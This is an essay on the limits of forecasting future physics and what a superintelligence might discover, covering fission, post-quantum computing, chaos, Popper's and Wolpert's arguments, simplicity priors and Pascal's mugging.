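An obvious objection is that people have always thought this. *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, suggests that the ancient Greeks and the physicists after Newton would have made the same claim. Carroll's answer, quoted in another blog post, *We Know All the Laws Underlying Everyday Phenomena* (2010), is that one everyday phenomenon that violates the Standard Model or general relativity would refute him, and nobody has found one. Refuting the same claim in 1900 would have been easy, because physicists could not explain how the Sun had shone for so long or why each chemical element gives off its own colours of light.

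Some people think that consciousness is such a phenomenon. The physicist Don Page writes in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that we have virtually no direct evidence about whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. This is true in that nobody has followed every particle in a living brain. But brains contain the same electrons and nuclei as everything else, and it would be surprising if they obeyed different laws there. Even Kent, who takes seriously the possibility of new laws connected with consciousness, accepts that present physics describes living creatures very well, so any new effects would have to be very subtle.

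Carroll himself lists some loopholes, including a force that depends on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produces it but a cantaloupe made of the same particles does not. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully. Adlam's *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) gives some reason to take this kind of idea seriously. She questions the assumption that whatever happens at large scales depends entirely on what happens at smaller ones. She argues that the equations connecting the two scales in quantum field theory mostly work in both directions, so they do not establish that the small scale is more fundamental. If some laws applied only to large arrangements of matter, experiments on a few particles at a time could miss them. However, Adlam argues only that such laws are possible and has no evidence of any particular one.

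Koberinski raises a more technical problem with naturalness, an assumption Carroll relies on. Naturalness is the usual assumption that the numerical coefficient of each extra term in an effective theory is neither very large nor very small. Applied to the mass of the Higgs boson, it implies that new physics should appear by about 10¹² electronvolts, or 10¹⁵ at most. But the Standard Model agrees so well with precise measurements that the same assumption also puts new physics far above 10¹⁵. The value it gives for the energy of empty space is 60 to 120 orders of magnitude too large. Koberinski thinks the next theory will probably not be an effective field theory. He adds that if physicists give up naturalness, they lose their general reason for expecting high-energy laws to have only small effects at low energies.

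This weakens Carroll's theoretical reasons more than his conclusion. In the case of the Higgs boson, the Standard Model kept working at energies where physicists expected it to fail. The experimental limits on new forces also apply whatever the next theory is.

Carroll's main conclusion leaves a bigger gap for a forecast about superintelligence, because it concerns things that already happen around us, and a superintelligence could create conditions that never occur in daily life. His claim about technology addresses such conditions, but it is weaker because it depends on nobody being able to imagine a use for the remaining particles, and a superintelligence might imagine one.

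### The example of nuclear fission

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium produces barium, a much lighter element, when neutrons strike it. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon realised that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery.

Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, tens of millions of times more than a typical chemical reaction between two atoms. Yet a neutron at room temperature, with about a fortieth of an electronvolt, can trigger the split. The uranium had stored the energy since before the Earth formed. Someone who dismissed nuclear physics in 1930 because everyday energies are low would have been badly wrong.

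Carroll's argument would not have worked in 1930, though. Nobody had a theory of the forces inside the nucleus, physicists had hardly explored that range of energies, and they did not discover the neutron until 1932. There were also plenty of signs that something was missing. Physicists had known since 1896 that uranium gives off radiation without any apparent source of energy, and a piece of radium stays warmer than its surroundings. Today's experiments reach hundreds of times the energy of fission and have found no comparable signs.

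Fission is also only partly an example of new physics. Meitner and Frisch explained it without a new law, by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid and calculating the energy released from the measured masses of nuclei and E = mc². The seven years from discovery to bomb are therefore also evidence of how quickly people can exploit a consequence of laws they already know if they spend enough money on it.

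### Why particle physics is unlikely to provide a new energy source

A modern equivalent of fission would need another large store of energy in matter and a practical way to release it. The store exists, since fission turns only about a thousandth of uranium's mass into energy, and turning all of it into energy would release about a thousand times as much. The difficulty is that protons and neutrons do not simply disappear. Successors to the water-tank experiments that ruled out the simplest SU(5) theory have established that if protons decay in the way that theory favours, their average lifetime is more than 10³⁴ years.

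Kent does not expect new physics to change this. Subatomic physics has advanced enormously since the 1930s without suggesting another way to release energy, and essentially none of the serious ideas about particles beyond the Standard Model suggest one either. He also sees no plausible reason to expect cold fusion, in which nuclei would fuse in simple equipment near room temperature. If it worked, it might provide cheap, clean energy as well as devastating new radiation weapons.

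There is at least one theoretical exception. Theories like SU(5) predict magnetic monopoles, particles with only one magnetic pole, north or south. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan independently calculated that a monopole passing through matter could make protons decay without being used up itself. The process would be an extraordinary source of energy. But nobody has found a monopole, and making one would probably take about 10²⁵ electronvolts, roughly a trillion times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider. A superintelligence that wanted to use monopoles would have to find some left over from the Big Bang.

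### Computers that go beyond quantum theory

Kent thinks new physics is more likely to have large effects through computing. Post-quantum theories are proposed replacements for, or extensions of, quantum theory that predict a different result in at least one experiment. Some would allow more powerful computers than quantum theory does.

Such computers might solve problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to find, such as fitting thousands of lectures into a timetable without clashes. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable answers NP, and the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve quickly P. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in NP, the NP-complete ones, are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

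A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ possible answers. An ordinary computer that tries them all might need 10³⁰ steps. A quantum computer can search them in about 10¹⁵ steps, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of choices.

Quantum computers can't do much better with this kind of search because quantum theory is linear. If we picture the state of a quantum bit as an arrow, every operation rotates all possible arrows together, so the angle between any two stays the same. In *Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems*, Abrams and Lloyd worked out what a computer could do if quantum theory were slightly nonlinear.

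Their computer first puts all 10³⁰ answers into a superposition and checks them in a single operation. It then reverses the step that created the superposition. If there are few correct answers, this almost always leaves the result in one quantum bit. The arrow for that bit points exactly at zero if no answer is correct, and leans away from zero by about 10⁻³⁰ radians if one is. A measurement would detect a difference this small only about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, and no rotation can increase the angle between the two arrows. But a nonlinear operation can, and if each use doubles the angle, 100 uses are enough to make the difference easy to measure.

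Kent writes that with a perfect nonlinear version of quantum theory, finding a solution would not be much harder than checking it. Whether P equals NP would remain an open mathematical question, because it is about ordinary computers, but the answer would have little practical importance for anyone with a computer based on the new theory.

This would be difficult because it needs extreme precision, and the stretching also magnifies errors. If the arrow starts out wrong by 10⁻²⁵ radians, the error swamps the signal. Each additional yes-or-no choice halves the error that the computer can tolerate. Kent thinks it unlikely that any post-quantum physics would provide the effectively infinite precision this would require.

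Abrams and Lloyd also describe a method that might avoid the problem. It marks the correct answer within the superposition, then doubles the number of marked answers at every step until all are marked. The method appears to tolerate small errors, at least in a nonlinear theory that Weinberg proposed. Scott Aaronson's survey *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, however, states the result only for computation without errors.

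Kent finds it less implausible that new physics would make computers significantly more powerful without making them perfect. He gives a 1 percent chance that post-quantum measurements will make computing much more powerful in the medium term.

Semiclassical gravity, if correct, might make more powerful computers possible. In this theory the gravitational field is classical and responds to the average position of quantum matter. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (Fedida and Kent, 2026) develops a new version in which a device could approximately read a quantum system's state from its gravitational field without disturbing the system, which quantum theory forbids. Other physicists had argued that semiclassical gravity would make NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as any in NP) easy, and had counted this as evidence against it. Fedida and Kent reply that we can find out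 how powerful computers can be by deriving it from a theory and testing the theory. They also say that the computing power of semiclassical gravity is unknown. It depends on how quickly the resources needed to measure a gravitational field grow with precision, and on the background noise, which could be severe because everything nearby has gravity too.

Another problem with most nonlinear versions of quantum theory is that they would let people send signals faster than light. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) quotes a finding by Bao, Bouland and Jordan that, in the theories they analysed, forbidding such signals is equivalent to being unable to solve NP-hard problems efficiently by brute force. A physicist who is confident that nothing can signal faster than light can therefore reject many of these proposals. The nonlinear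 version that Fedida and Kent developed avoids this objection because it does not allow such signals. However, every experiment so far agrees with linear quantum theory to high accuracy, and Abrams and Lloyd themselves believe that quantum theory is exactly linear.

If new physics made it possible to build a computer that solved NP-complete problems quickly, the effects could be much larger than those of a new particle. Such a computer could break most of the encryption on the internet and find any mathematical proof of reasonable length. It could also speed up physics research, because finding the shortest program that reproduces a set of data within a fixed number of steps is itself a problem in NP. The improvement would be modest for some practical problems, such as planning delivery routes, where ordinary computers already find routes close to the shortest.

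### Knowing the equation without being able to solve it

More powerful computers would be valuable because physicists often know the relevant law but can't calculate what follows from it. One example is a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. In principle, physicists can calculate it from the Schrödinger equation, which they have had since 1926.

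The trouble is that electrons repel each other, so the calculation cannot treat them one at a time. Suppose a computer divides space into a grid with K points in each of three directions. To describe N electrons exactly, it needs a number for every combination of positions:

K³ᴺ

The smallest unit of table salt has one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, with 28 electrons between them. Even on a crude grid with 10 points in each direction, a computer would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer with a million times as much memory could handle two more electrons.

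Physicists use approximations instead. The most popular method, density functional theory, works with the overall density of electrons rather than every combination of positions. In its simplest form, the time it takes grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and it often gives band gaps that are too small by half or more. A more accurate method called GW takes time that grows with the fourth power. Suppose that for 100 electrons the simpler method takes a minute and GW takes 100 minutes:

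| Electrons | Density functional theory | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even a careful GW calculation can miss the band gap of diamond, one of the simplest crystals, by about 8 percent.

A superintelligence would probably find better approximations, but nobody knows how good they could get. It could also use a quantum computer, which needs only a few more quantum bits for each extra electron. However, computer scientists believe that some problems about the lowest-energy state of many particles are hard even for quantum computers. When calculation failed, the superintelligence could make a sample and measure it. It might have to do this even when calculation succeeded, because a real sample has impurities that the ideal calculation leaves out. It would then have to wait for experiments, as it did when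 it was looking for the law.

New fundamental laws would not help much with any of this. A theory of quantum gravity would give almost exactly the same band gap for diamond as the Schrödinger equation does, and the calculation would be harder. The exception is a computer that uses physics beyond quantum mechanics, because it would help us calculate the consequences of every other law.

### Chaos

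Chaos would limit a superintelligence's forecasts even if it knew all the laws of physics and had an enormous computer, because small errors in measuring a chaotic system's starting state grow exponentially.

If an error starts at size δ and grows at a rate λ, it reaches a size Δ that makes the forecast useless after a time of:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better measurements extend forecasts of chaotic systems very little, because small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements that are twice as accurate extend the forecast by two days, and measurements that are a thousand times as accurate extend it by only about 20. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts reported in 2023 that after about 10 days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere did worse than a guess from historical averages for the same place. Forecasts can't keep improving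 forever, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how exactly anyone can know both the position and motion of a particle at once, and chaos can amplify this uncertainty until it affects large objects.

Some facts about chaotic systems remain predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson expect a superintelligence to be better than we are at finding such patterns. In some systems even the averages change chaotically, so there are fewer patterns to find. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict.

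A superintelligence would have less trouble with machines it designed itself. It could avoid chaotic designs, or measure continually and correct errors while they were still small, as an autopilot does in gusty wind. It could not control the whole atmosphere this way unless it had sensors and controls everywhere.

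## Why the content of future physics cannot be predicted

A forecaster can use experimental limits to work out how strong an undiscovered force could be at a given distance. It is much harder to describe the force itself, or to write down the equation that a superintelligence would find. The philosopher Karl Popper believed he had shown that no scientific method could do this.

### Popper's argument

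Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* attacks the belief that history follows laws from which a scholar can work out where society is heading. In a preface written in 1957, he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that there cannot be a theory of history that works like theoretical physics, which he mentioned only as an example of a real science.

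*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who expected the growing population to run out of food and starve. Malthus reasoned from the best knowledge of his day, but he could not allow for what people would later learn about producing food.

The argument depends on the premise that nobody can predict future knowledge. Popper thought this premise convincing as it stood. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a physicist in 1900 had predicted that within fifteen years somebody would explain gravity as the curvature of space and time, and had supplied the equation, he would have discovered general relativity himself rather than predicted its discovery. Without the equation and the curvature, he would have predicted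 only that somebody would publish a new theory of gravity.

Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had one, which he eventually published in *The Open Universe* (1982). The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a complete prediction would have to cover the work of making the prediction, so the predictor could not finish in time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge either.

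The proof concerns predictors that try to predict themselves, so it doesn't apply to an outsider who knows more. A physics teacher can predict fairly well what her students will know by the summer because she already knows it. Similarly, a superintelligence that had found a new law could predict that human physicists would find it too, but it couldn't predict its own next discovery this way. Humans trying to predict what the superintelligence will find are in the same position as the students, who don't yet know the material.

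Popper also believed that the universe is not fully deterministic, and both McDonough and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connect his premise with that belief. But the example of the physicist in 1900 doesn't depend on it, because even in a fully deterministic universe he would have had to work out general relativity before he could describe it.

### Whether the premise is true by definition

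Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's conclusion follows only from how he defines his terms. He defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and do not have now, so by definition nobody has it now. The article compares him to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the right answer to a question they don't know the right answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains such a question. Similarly, Popper's definition does not show that there is anything left to discover. The article thinks it likely that there is, but denies that logic can prove it.

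The objection is correct, but it does not refute the useful part of the premise. A detailed prediction of a discovery contains the discovery, so anyone forecasting the next century's physics in detail would have to do that physics first.

A forecaster might try to get around this by predicting which theory scientists will come to accept, without claiming to know that it is true. This rarely works if she trusts those scientists. Her credence in a theory today should then equal the average of the credences she might have after hearing their verdict, weighted by how likely she thinks each verdict is:

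credence now = Σ (probability of a verdict × credence after that verdict)

Suppose a physicist is 30 percent confident that dark matter consists of weakly interacting massive particles (WIMPs), and expects an experiment to settle the question. She must then think there is a 30 percent chance that the experiment will confirm WIMPs and a 70 percent chance that it will rule them out. If she were 90 percent sure that it would confirm them, she ought to be 90 percent sure of WIMPs already. She can confidently predict that her credence will change, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

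The philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, reconstructs Popper's argument and defends it against some of its critics, but concludes that it relies on a weak form of historicism itself. This may be because Popper has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and influencing events. These are general claims about the future course of history, which he says nobody can predict.

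Another objection, which Mises Wire mentions but does not pursue, matters more for physics. People at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make one, so perhaps we can predict the general idea of a discovery. Popper could accept this example, because the prediction described what the device would do but not how it would work, which inventors still had to discover.

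### Neptune and the Higgs boson

Scientists have sometimes described a thing accurately years before anyone observed it, which looks like a counterexample to Popper.

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Working independently, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law of gravity was exactly right and that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course, and they calculated where that planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, using a telescope in Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had given him.

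Popper liked to cite the discovery of Neptune as a severe test that Newton's theory had passed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos disagreed, arguing that nobody would have abandoned the theory if Galle had not found the planet. Astronomers would have blamed the Earth's atmosphere, or supposed that a belt of asteroids was hiding Neptune. Either way, Adams and Le Verrier predicted a new object by working out the consequences of a law that was already about 160 years old. The same method failed when Le Verrier applied it to Mercury, because it assumed that Newton's law was exact and so could not lead him to a new law.

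The Higgs boson is a better counterexample because it was new physics. Peter Higgs and several others published the mechanism in 1964, and Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle. CERN's physicists found the particle 48 years later. Until then, physicists didn't know whether it existed, and theorists had worked out alternatives.

Higgs and others wrote a theory rather than predicting a future one, and CERN found the evidence for it in 2012. To predict that discovery in 1950, someone would have had to invent the Higgs mechanism then. Even the complete theory did not fix the particle's mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range of energies until they found the particle at about 125 billion electronvolts.

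Both cases are consistent with Popper's argument, but they show that it rules out only predicting a theory that nobody has thought of. The right theory may already be in print but untested. Between 1964 and 2012, a reader could have found the correct account of the Higgs boson in the journals, alongside several wrong ones. The correct account of dark matter may also have been published already.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

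The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, gives a reason to doubt that we can predict the content of future physics. Scientists often choose a theory by listing the possible explanations and ruling out all but one, which works only if the true explanation was on the list. Stanford argues that it often wasn't, because scientists repeatedly failed to think of a theory that the evidence already supported as well as their own and that their successors later accepted. This differs from the pessimistic induction, which is about how often successful theories turn out to be false.

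One of his cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which he called gemmules. He thought they gathered in the reproductive organs and developed into the same parts in the offspring, so that a father's nose helped to produce his daughter's nose. Darwin did not seriously consider that the two noses might have a common cause, in some material that passes down the generations and shapes each nose separately, which is roughly what biologists now believe about genes. The evidence available in 1868 did not rule this out, and Darwin had thought about heredity for decades.

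Critics reply that Stanford has too few examples. His main evidence is three nineteenth-century theories of heredity, by Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, and a young branch of biology may be a poor guide to modern physics. But physics has at least one similar case. Everything astronomers knew about gravity in 1750 fitted general relativity as well as it fitted Newton's theory, but none of them could have proposed general relativity, because the geometry Einstein used goes back to work that Bernhard Riemann presented in 1854.

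A different reply is that we should believe only the best-supported parts of a theory, such as its equations or the particles that experimenters can manipulate. Any alternative not yet conceived would probably keep those parts. This is a good defence of present physics, but it doesn't help predict what the next theory will add.

If Stanford is right, we should reserve some credence for explanations of dark matter that nobody has published. We can't tell from his historical cases how much. A superintelligence would presumably think of many more alternatives than we do, so the theory it ends up with is less likely to be one that we have already published.

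### Questions that nobody can ask yet

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher was even more pessimistic, arguing that we can predict neither the questions future scientists will ask nor the answers they will find. Scientists need concepts to ask questions, and they acquire many of those concepts only by making discoveries. An ancient swordsmith could not have wondered how much carbon his blade contained, because he had no concept of carbon as an element. No physicist in 1890 could have asked why quarks come in three families.

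Rescher also pointed out that forecasts become less secure as they become more informative. Someone who looks at a tree can be sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards tall, fairly sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and not at all sure that it is exactly 25. Similarly, the forecast that physicists will discover something new in the next hundred years is safe but too vague to use, while a more useful one, such as a forecast of the dark matter particle's mass, is probably wrong.

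Experts do badly at making informative predictions about future physics. Around 1930 Robert Millikan, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics, thought it very unlikely that anyone would ever get much usable energy out of the atom. Hahn and Strassmann split uranium less than ten years later.

We also can't measure how much physics is left to discover. Geologists can estimate the world's undiscovered oil because they know the size of the Earth and how much of it they have explored. Physicists don't know how much physics there is in total, so they have no basis for claiming to have found 90 percent of it, or 10 percent.

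Rescher's claim is too strong if it is meant to cover all questions. By 1935 scientists knew about the missing mass in galaxy clusters, the quantum measurement problem and the difficulty of combining quantum theory with gravity. A prediction then that these problems would still be open in 2026 would have been correct. But a question can disappear without being answered. Many physicists in the late nineteenth century wanted to know how fast the Earth moves through the ether, but Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity made the ether unnecessary. The question "What is dark matter made of?" could disappear too if a change to the law of gravity explained the observations, although most astronomers doubt that it will.

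### What a forecaster can still say

Even if these arguments are right, a forecaster can still predict that there will be a new theory. Popper would have warned against inferring this from the record of past discoveries alone, because that record is a trend, and a trend, unlike a law, can stop when the conditions behind it change. The conflict between general relativity and quantum theory is a better reason, because at least one of them must be replaced or modified where they clash, even if no one ever finds out how.

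A physicist can predict that a new theory will reproduce the successful results of the old ones, and can name a problem it will have to solve. In 1900, a physicist could have correctly predicted that the next theory of gravity would agree almost exactly with Newton's for the planets and would explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

They would not have led him to curved space. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall had already found a way to meet both conditions. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and Hall changed the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016. This gives Mercury the right drift and barely changes the strength of gravity between the planets. About ten years later, Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's orbit ruled it out. In 1913 Gunnar Nordström published a more sophisticated theory, which agreed with Newton's where gravity is weak and with Einstein's special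 relativity. It gave Mercury's orbit a small drift in the wrong direction, and it implied that gravity does not bend light.

A forecaster can use conditions like these to reject a proposed law, and today's experiments impose far more of them than Hall had to meet. But someone still has to propose the right law.

### Wolpert's theorem

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert proved that there is a limit to what any reasoner inside the universe can know, however intelligent it is. He starts from an "inference device", which is anything that can be set up to address a question and then answers yes or no, such as an astronomer with a telescope, a computer that forecasts the weather, or a memory of the past. A device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some way of setting up the device guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is this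 the value?"

Let Y be the device's answer, with Y = 1 for yes and Y = −1 for no. Now ask it, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If the answer is yes, it is wrong, and if the answer is no, it is wrong as well. A correct answer would need

Y = −Y

which neither 1 nor −1 satisfies. So for every device there is something that it cannot infer.

An ordinary-sounding question about the future can have the same effect without mentioning the device. We could take all the possible states of the universe at eleven o'clock in which the device is about to answer yes, work out what each will have become by noon, and ask the device whether the state of the universe at noon will be outside the resulting set.

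Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, applies the result to an intellect imagined by Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knew the position of everything and all the forces at work, and could therefore calculate the whole future. No such intellect could exist inside the universe it was predicting, even if that universe were deterministic. The proof does not use chaos, quantum uncertainty or the speed of light, and it holds however powerful the intellect's computer is. Help from other intellects would not change this, because the whole team counts as one larger device, which also has a question it cannot answer.

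Predictors can sometimes allow for the effects of their own predictions. A central bank knows that its inflation forecast will change how people behave, and it can look for a figure that will still be right after they have reacted. Wolpert notes that engineers routinely deal with this kind of problem, but he constructs his own question so that any answer becomes wrong once it is given.

Wolpert has a second theorem, about pairs of devices. Suppose one device, Alice, is asked whether Bob's answer is yes, and the other, Bob, is asked whether Alice's answer is no. If Alice is correct, their answers are the same, and if Bob is correct, their answers are different, so at least one of them is wrong. This assumes that the choice of question for one does not restrict the choice for the other. So a universe can contain at most one such device that can infer all the others. Marshall (2018), in *New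 proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*, reports that Wolpert jokingly calls a result of this kind "the monotheism theorem".

Marshall presents Wolpert's work as a humbling message to would-be superintelligences. The theorem does mean that a superintelligence could not know everything, but it guarantees only a small gap in the superintelligence's knowledge, and a different device may be able to answer the question that the first cannot. More importantly, Wolpert considers only histories of the universe that obey its laws, whatever those are. The laws are the same in all of these histories, so the theorem does not limit what a device could find out about them. Whether protons decay, for example, is not a question about the device's own answer. A superintelligence could perhaps learn every law of nature without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also does not establish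 how well humans could guess those laws in advance.

Other limits depend on what the laws are. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) study a simple universe of classical particles in which nothing happens by chance. An observer in this universe is also made of particles and can learn about an object only by interacting with it. If the observer's record includes its own entire state, but it has only partial information about the initial state of its measuring equipment, it can learn at most half of the object's variables, such as where each particle is but not how fast it is moving. This resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although the model contains no quantum theory. Gonda and colleagues assume that the observer already knows how the interaction works, so their limits apply to what it can learn about the particles. The model leaves open whether the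 observer could have discovered the laws for itself.

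## How speculation about unknown physics becomes arbitrary

Even if we cannot predict which law a superintelligence would find, we can invent candidate laws and work out what each would allow. Every step of such an argument may be valid while the conclusion depends entirely on which candidate the author happened to pick. We can see where this goes wrong using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities as data come in.

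### Laws that agree about everything so far

Let A and B be two proposed laws, and let D be everything physicists have measured up to now. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them as:

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the odds before any data came in. The fraction before it compares how well the two laws predicted the data, and it equals one if both laws give every measurement the same probability. In that case, even a century of experiments would not change the odds.

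Anyone can write a pair of rival laws by adding different clauses to known physics about conditions that have never occurred in any laboratory or star. In one law, signals might travel at ten times the speed of light above a certain energy density. In the other, they might travel at a thousand times the speed of light above that density, or matter might fall apart. No existing measurement counts for or against any of these versions.

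A simplicity prior, which gives longer descriptions less weight, does penalise the additions. If a clause takes 30 bits to state, known physics with the clause starts out about a billion times less probable than known physics alone. That is a good reason to doubt any particular clause, but there may be as many as a billion clauses of that length, so their combined probability can be substantial. The prior also gives no reason to prefer the clause about faster signals to the one in which matter falls apart.

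### The choice of language

The penalty depends on the language used to measure length. Kent, who wants to use description length to judge new theories of cosmology, acknowledges that this leaves some uncertainty about how to apply the method to real science, which is written in a mixture of ordinary language and mathematics. He says the uncertainty is finite.

It is finite because anyone can translate. A law that has a short description in an old language has one in a new language too, consisting of the old description plus a program that translates it. If the program takes c bits, then for every hypothesis H:

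L_new(H) ≤ L_old(H) + c

Suppose translation takes 100 bits in each direction. Changing the language could then make A's description 100 bits longer and B's 100 bits shorter, which would shift the odds between them by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Evidence can overcome even a shift this large. If each measurement favours one law by eight to one, it provides 3 bits of evidence, so 67 measurements are enough to offset the 200 bits. That is why astronomers comparing Newton's theory with Einstein's never had to worry about the language. But if two laws predict the same result for every measurement, each measurement provides zero bits, and no number of measurements can offset the shift.

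Physicists' own notations can differ in this way. A rule for faster-than-light signals is short if the laws are written using a single universal time, but it becomes a long and awkward exception in Einstein's notation, which has the speed of light built into its geometry. Einstein's notation makes the tested laws short, which is a reason to prefer it, but in 1890 the same argument would have favoured universal time.

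Kent also points out that there are only finitely many theories of any given length, so a finite amount of data can confirm or refute them. This is true if the theories differ about something observers can measure. He has in mind theories about the history of the universe, for which astronomers have a great deal of data. His argument doesn't help with clauses about conditions that nobody has produced.

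### Three invented laws

Laws that predict the same results for every past experiment can predict completely different results for a future machine. Suppose a government must decide whether to build a machine that would create conditions never seen before, and its advisers have thought of three possible laws, all consistent with existing data. Under the first, the machine would provide energy so cheaply that it saved a billion lives. Under the second, it would allow faster-than-light signals, which the advisers guess would save two billion. Under the third, advanced experiments trigger a hazard, and the machine would kill all eight billion people alive. If none of the laws is true, the machine does nothing interesting. The example ignores the cost of building it.

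| Invented law | Lives saved if true | First adviser's credence | Expected lives saved | Second adviser's credence | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap energy | 1 billion | 6 in a million | 6,000 | 6 in a million | 6,000 |
| Faster-than-light signals | 2 billion | 2 in a million | 4,000 | 2 in a million | 4,000 |
| Hazard | −8 billion | 1 in a million | −8,000 | 2 in a million | −16,000 |
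| Total | | | 2,000 | | −6,000 |

The first adviser recommends building the machine and the second recommends against it. They disagree only because describing the hazard takes one fewer bit in the second adviser's language, which doubles the hazard's weight. A third adviser agrees with the second about the hazard but uses a notation in which faster-than-light signals take three fewer bits to describe. That raises the credence in such signals to 16 in a million and the total to 22,000 lives saved, so the third adviser recommends building the machine.

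All three advisers are more than 99.99 percent sure that none of the invented laws is true, and they would explain every past experiment the same way, so no existing evidence can settle their disagreement. The numbers of lives are as uncertain as the credences, and doubling one of those numbers can also reverse the advice.

The conclusion that a superintelligence could send signals faster than light likewise comes from choosing a law that permits such signals. The machine could not send them under the other two laws, however intelligent it was.

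### Pascal's mugging

The stakes in the advisers' example were limited, because the machine could not kill more people than were alive. Without a limit, the reasoning gets much worse. In Pascal's mugging, a tiny probability of an enormous outcome dominates a decision and makes it a bad one. Yudkowsky coined the term in 2007 with a story about a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it.

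The stranger is almost certainly lying, but he can make the number of people he threatens as large as he likes. Writing 10¹⁰⁰ takes only one more digit than writing 10¹⁰, so under a simplicity prior the bigger threat is only slightly less probable, while the number of victims is 10⁹⁰ times as large. Someone who multiplies the probability by the number of lives will hand over the money every time the stranger makes such a threat.

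The known laws of physics cannot make the stranger's claim anywhere near improbable enough to offset a number like 10¹⁰⁰, because his magic powers would come from unknown physics. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant said he was comfortable ruling out the creation or killing of 10¹⁰⁰ people on the grounds that physics does not allow it. Another asked whether he would refuse to bet one penny against ten billion dollars that future cosmologists will think it physically possible to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy people. The bet is worth taking for anyone who gives this a probability above one in a trillion, and few people can honestly be that sure that cosmologists will never believe it.

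Philosophers and others have suggested several repairs. One is to limit how good or bad any outcome can count as, but nobody has a principled way to choose the limit. Another is to ignore every probability below some threshold, but then a reckless company could divide a risk of one in a thousand into a million separate risks of one in a billion and ignore them all. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty that lowers the probability as the number of people grows. If 10¹⁰⁰ people exist, very few of them can decide what happens to all the rest, so you are extremely unlikely to be one of those few. This works well against the stranger, but less well against someone who promises a single person enormous happiness.

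### Whether opposite speculations cancel

A more popular reply is that the wild possibilities cancel out. For every law under which the machine does enormous good, there is an equally simple law under which it does as much harm, so a sensible person can ignore both. People have long made a similar objection to Pascal's original wager, which argues for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. They object that some other god might reward only unbelievers.

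It is reasonable to ignore two opposite possibilities when nothing distinguishes them. A law under which blinking at noon saves a distant galaxy is no more credible than one under which it destroys the galaxy, so nobody needs to take either into account.

However, when the stakes are large, two opposite laws cancel only if their credences are exactly equal. Suppose each has a credence of about one in a billion, but one credence is larger than the other by one part in a million. That leaves a difference of 10⁻¹⁵. If 10²⁰ lives are at stake, the difference amounts to 100,000 lives in expectation. Anyone who claims that the two credences are exactly equal has chosen a prior, which needs as much defence as any other.

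Treating opposite possibilities as cancelling out is also unjustified when there is a mechanism to examine. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists calculated how fast the burning air would lose energy and concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. They did not dismiss the concern by replying that the bomb might equally well prevent some other disaster.

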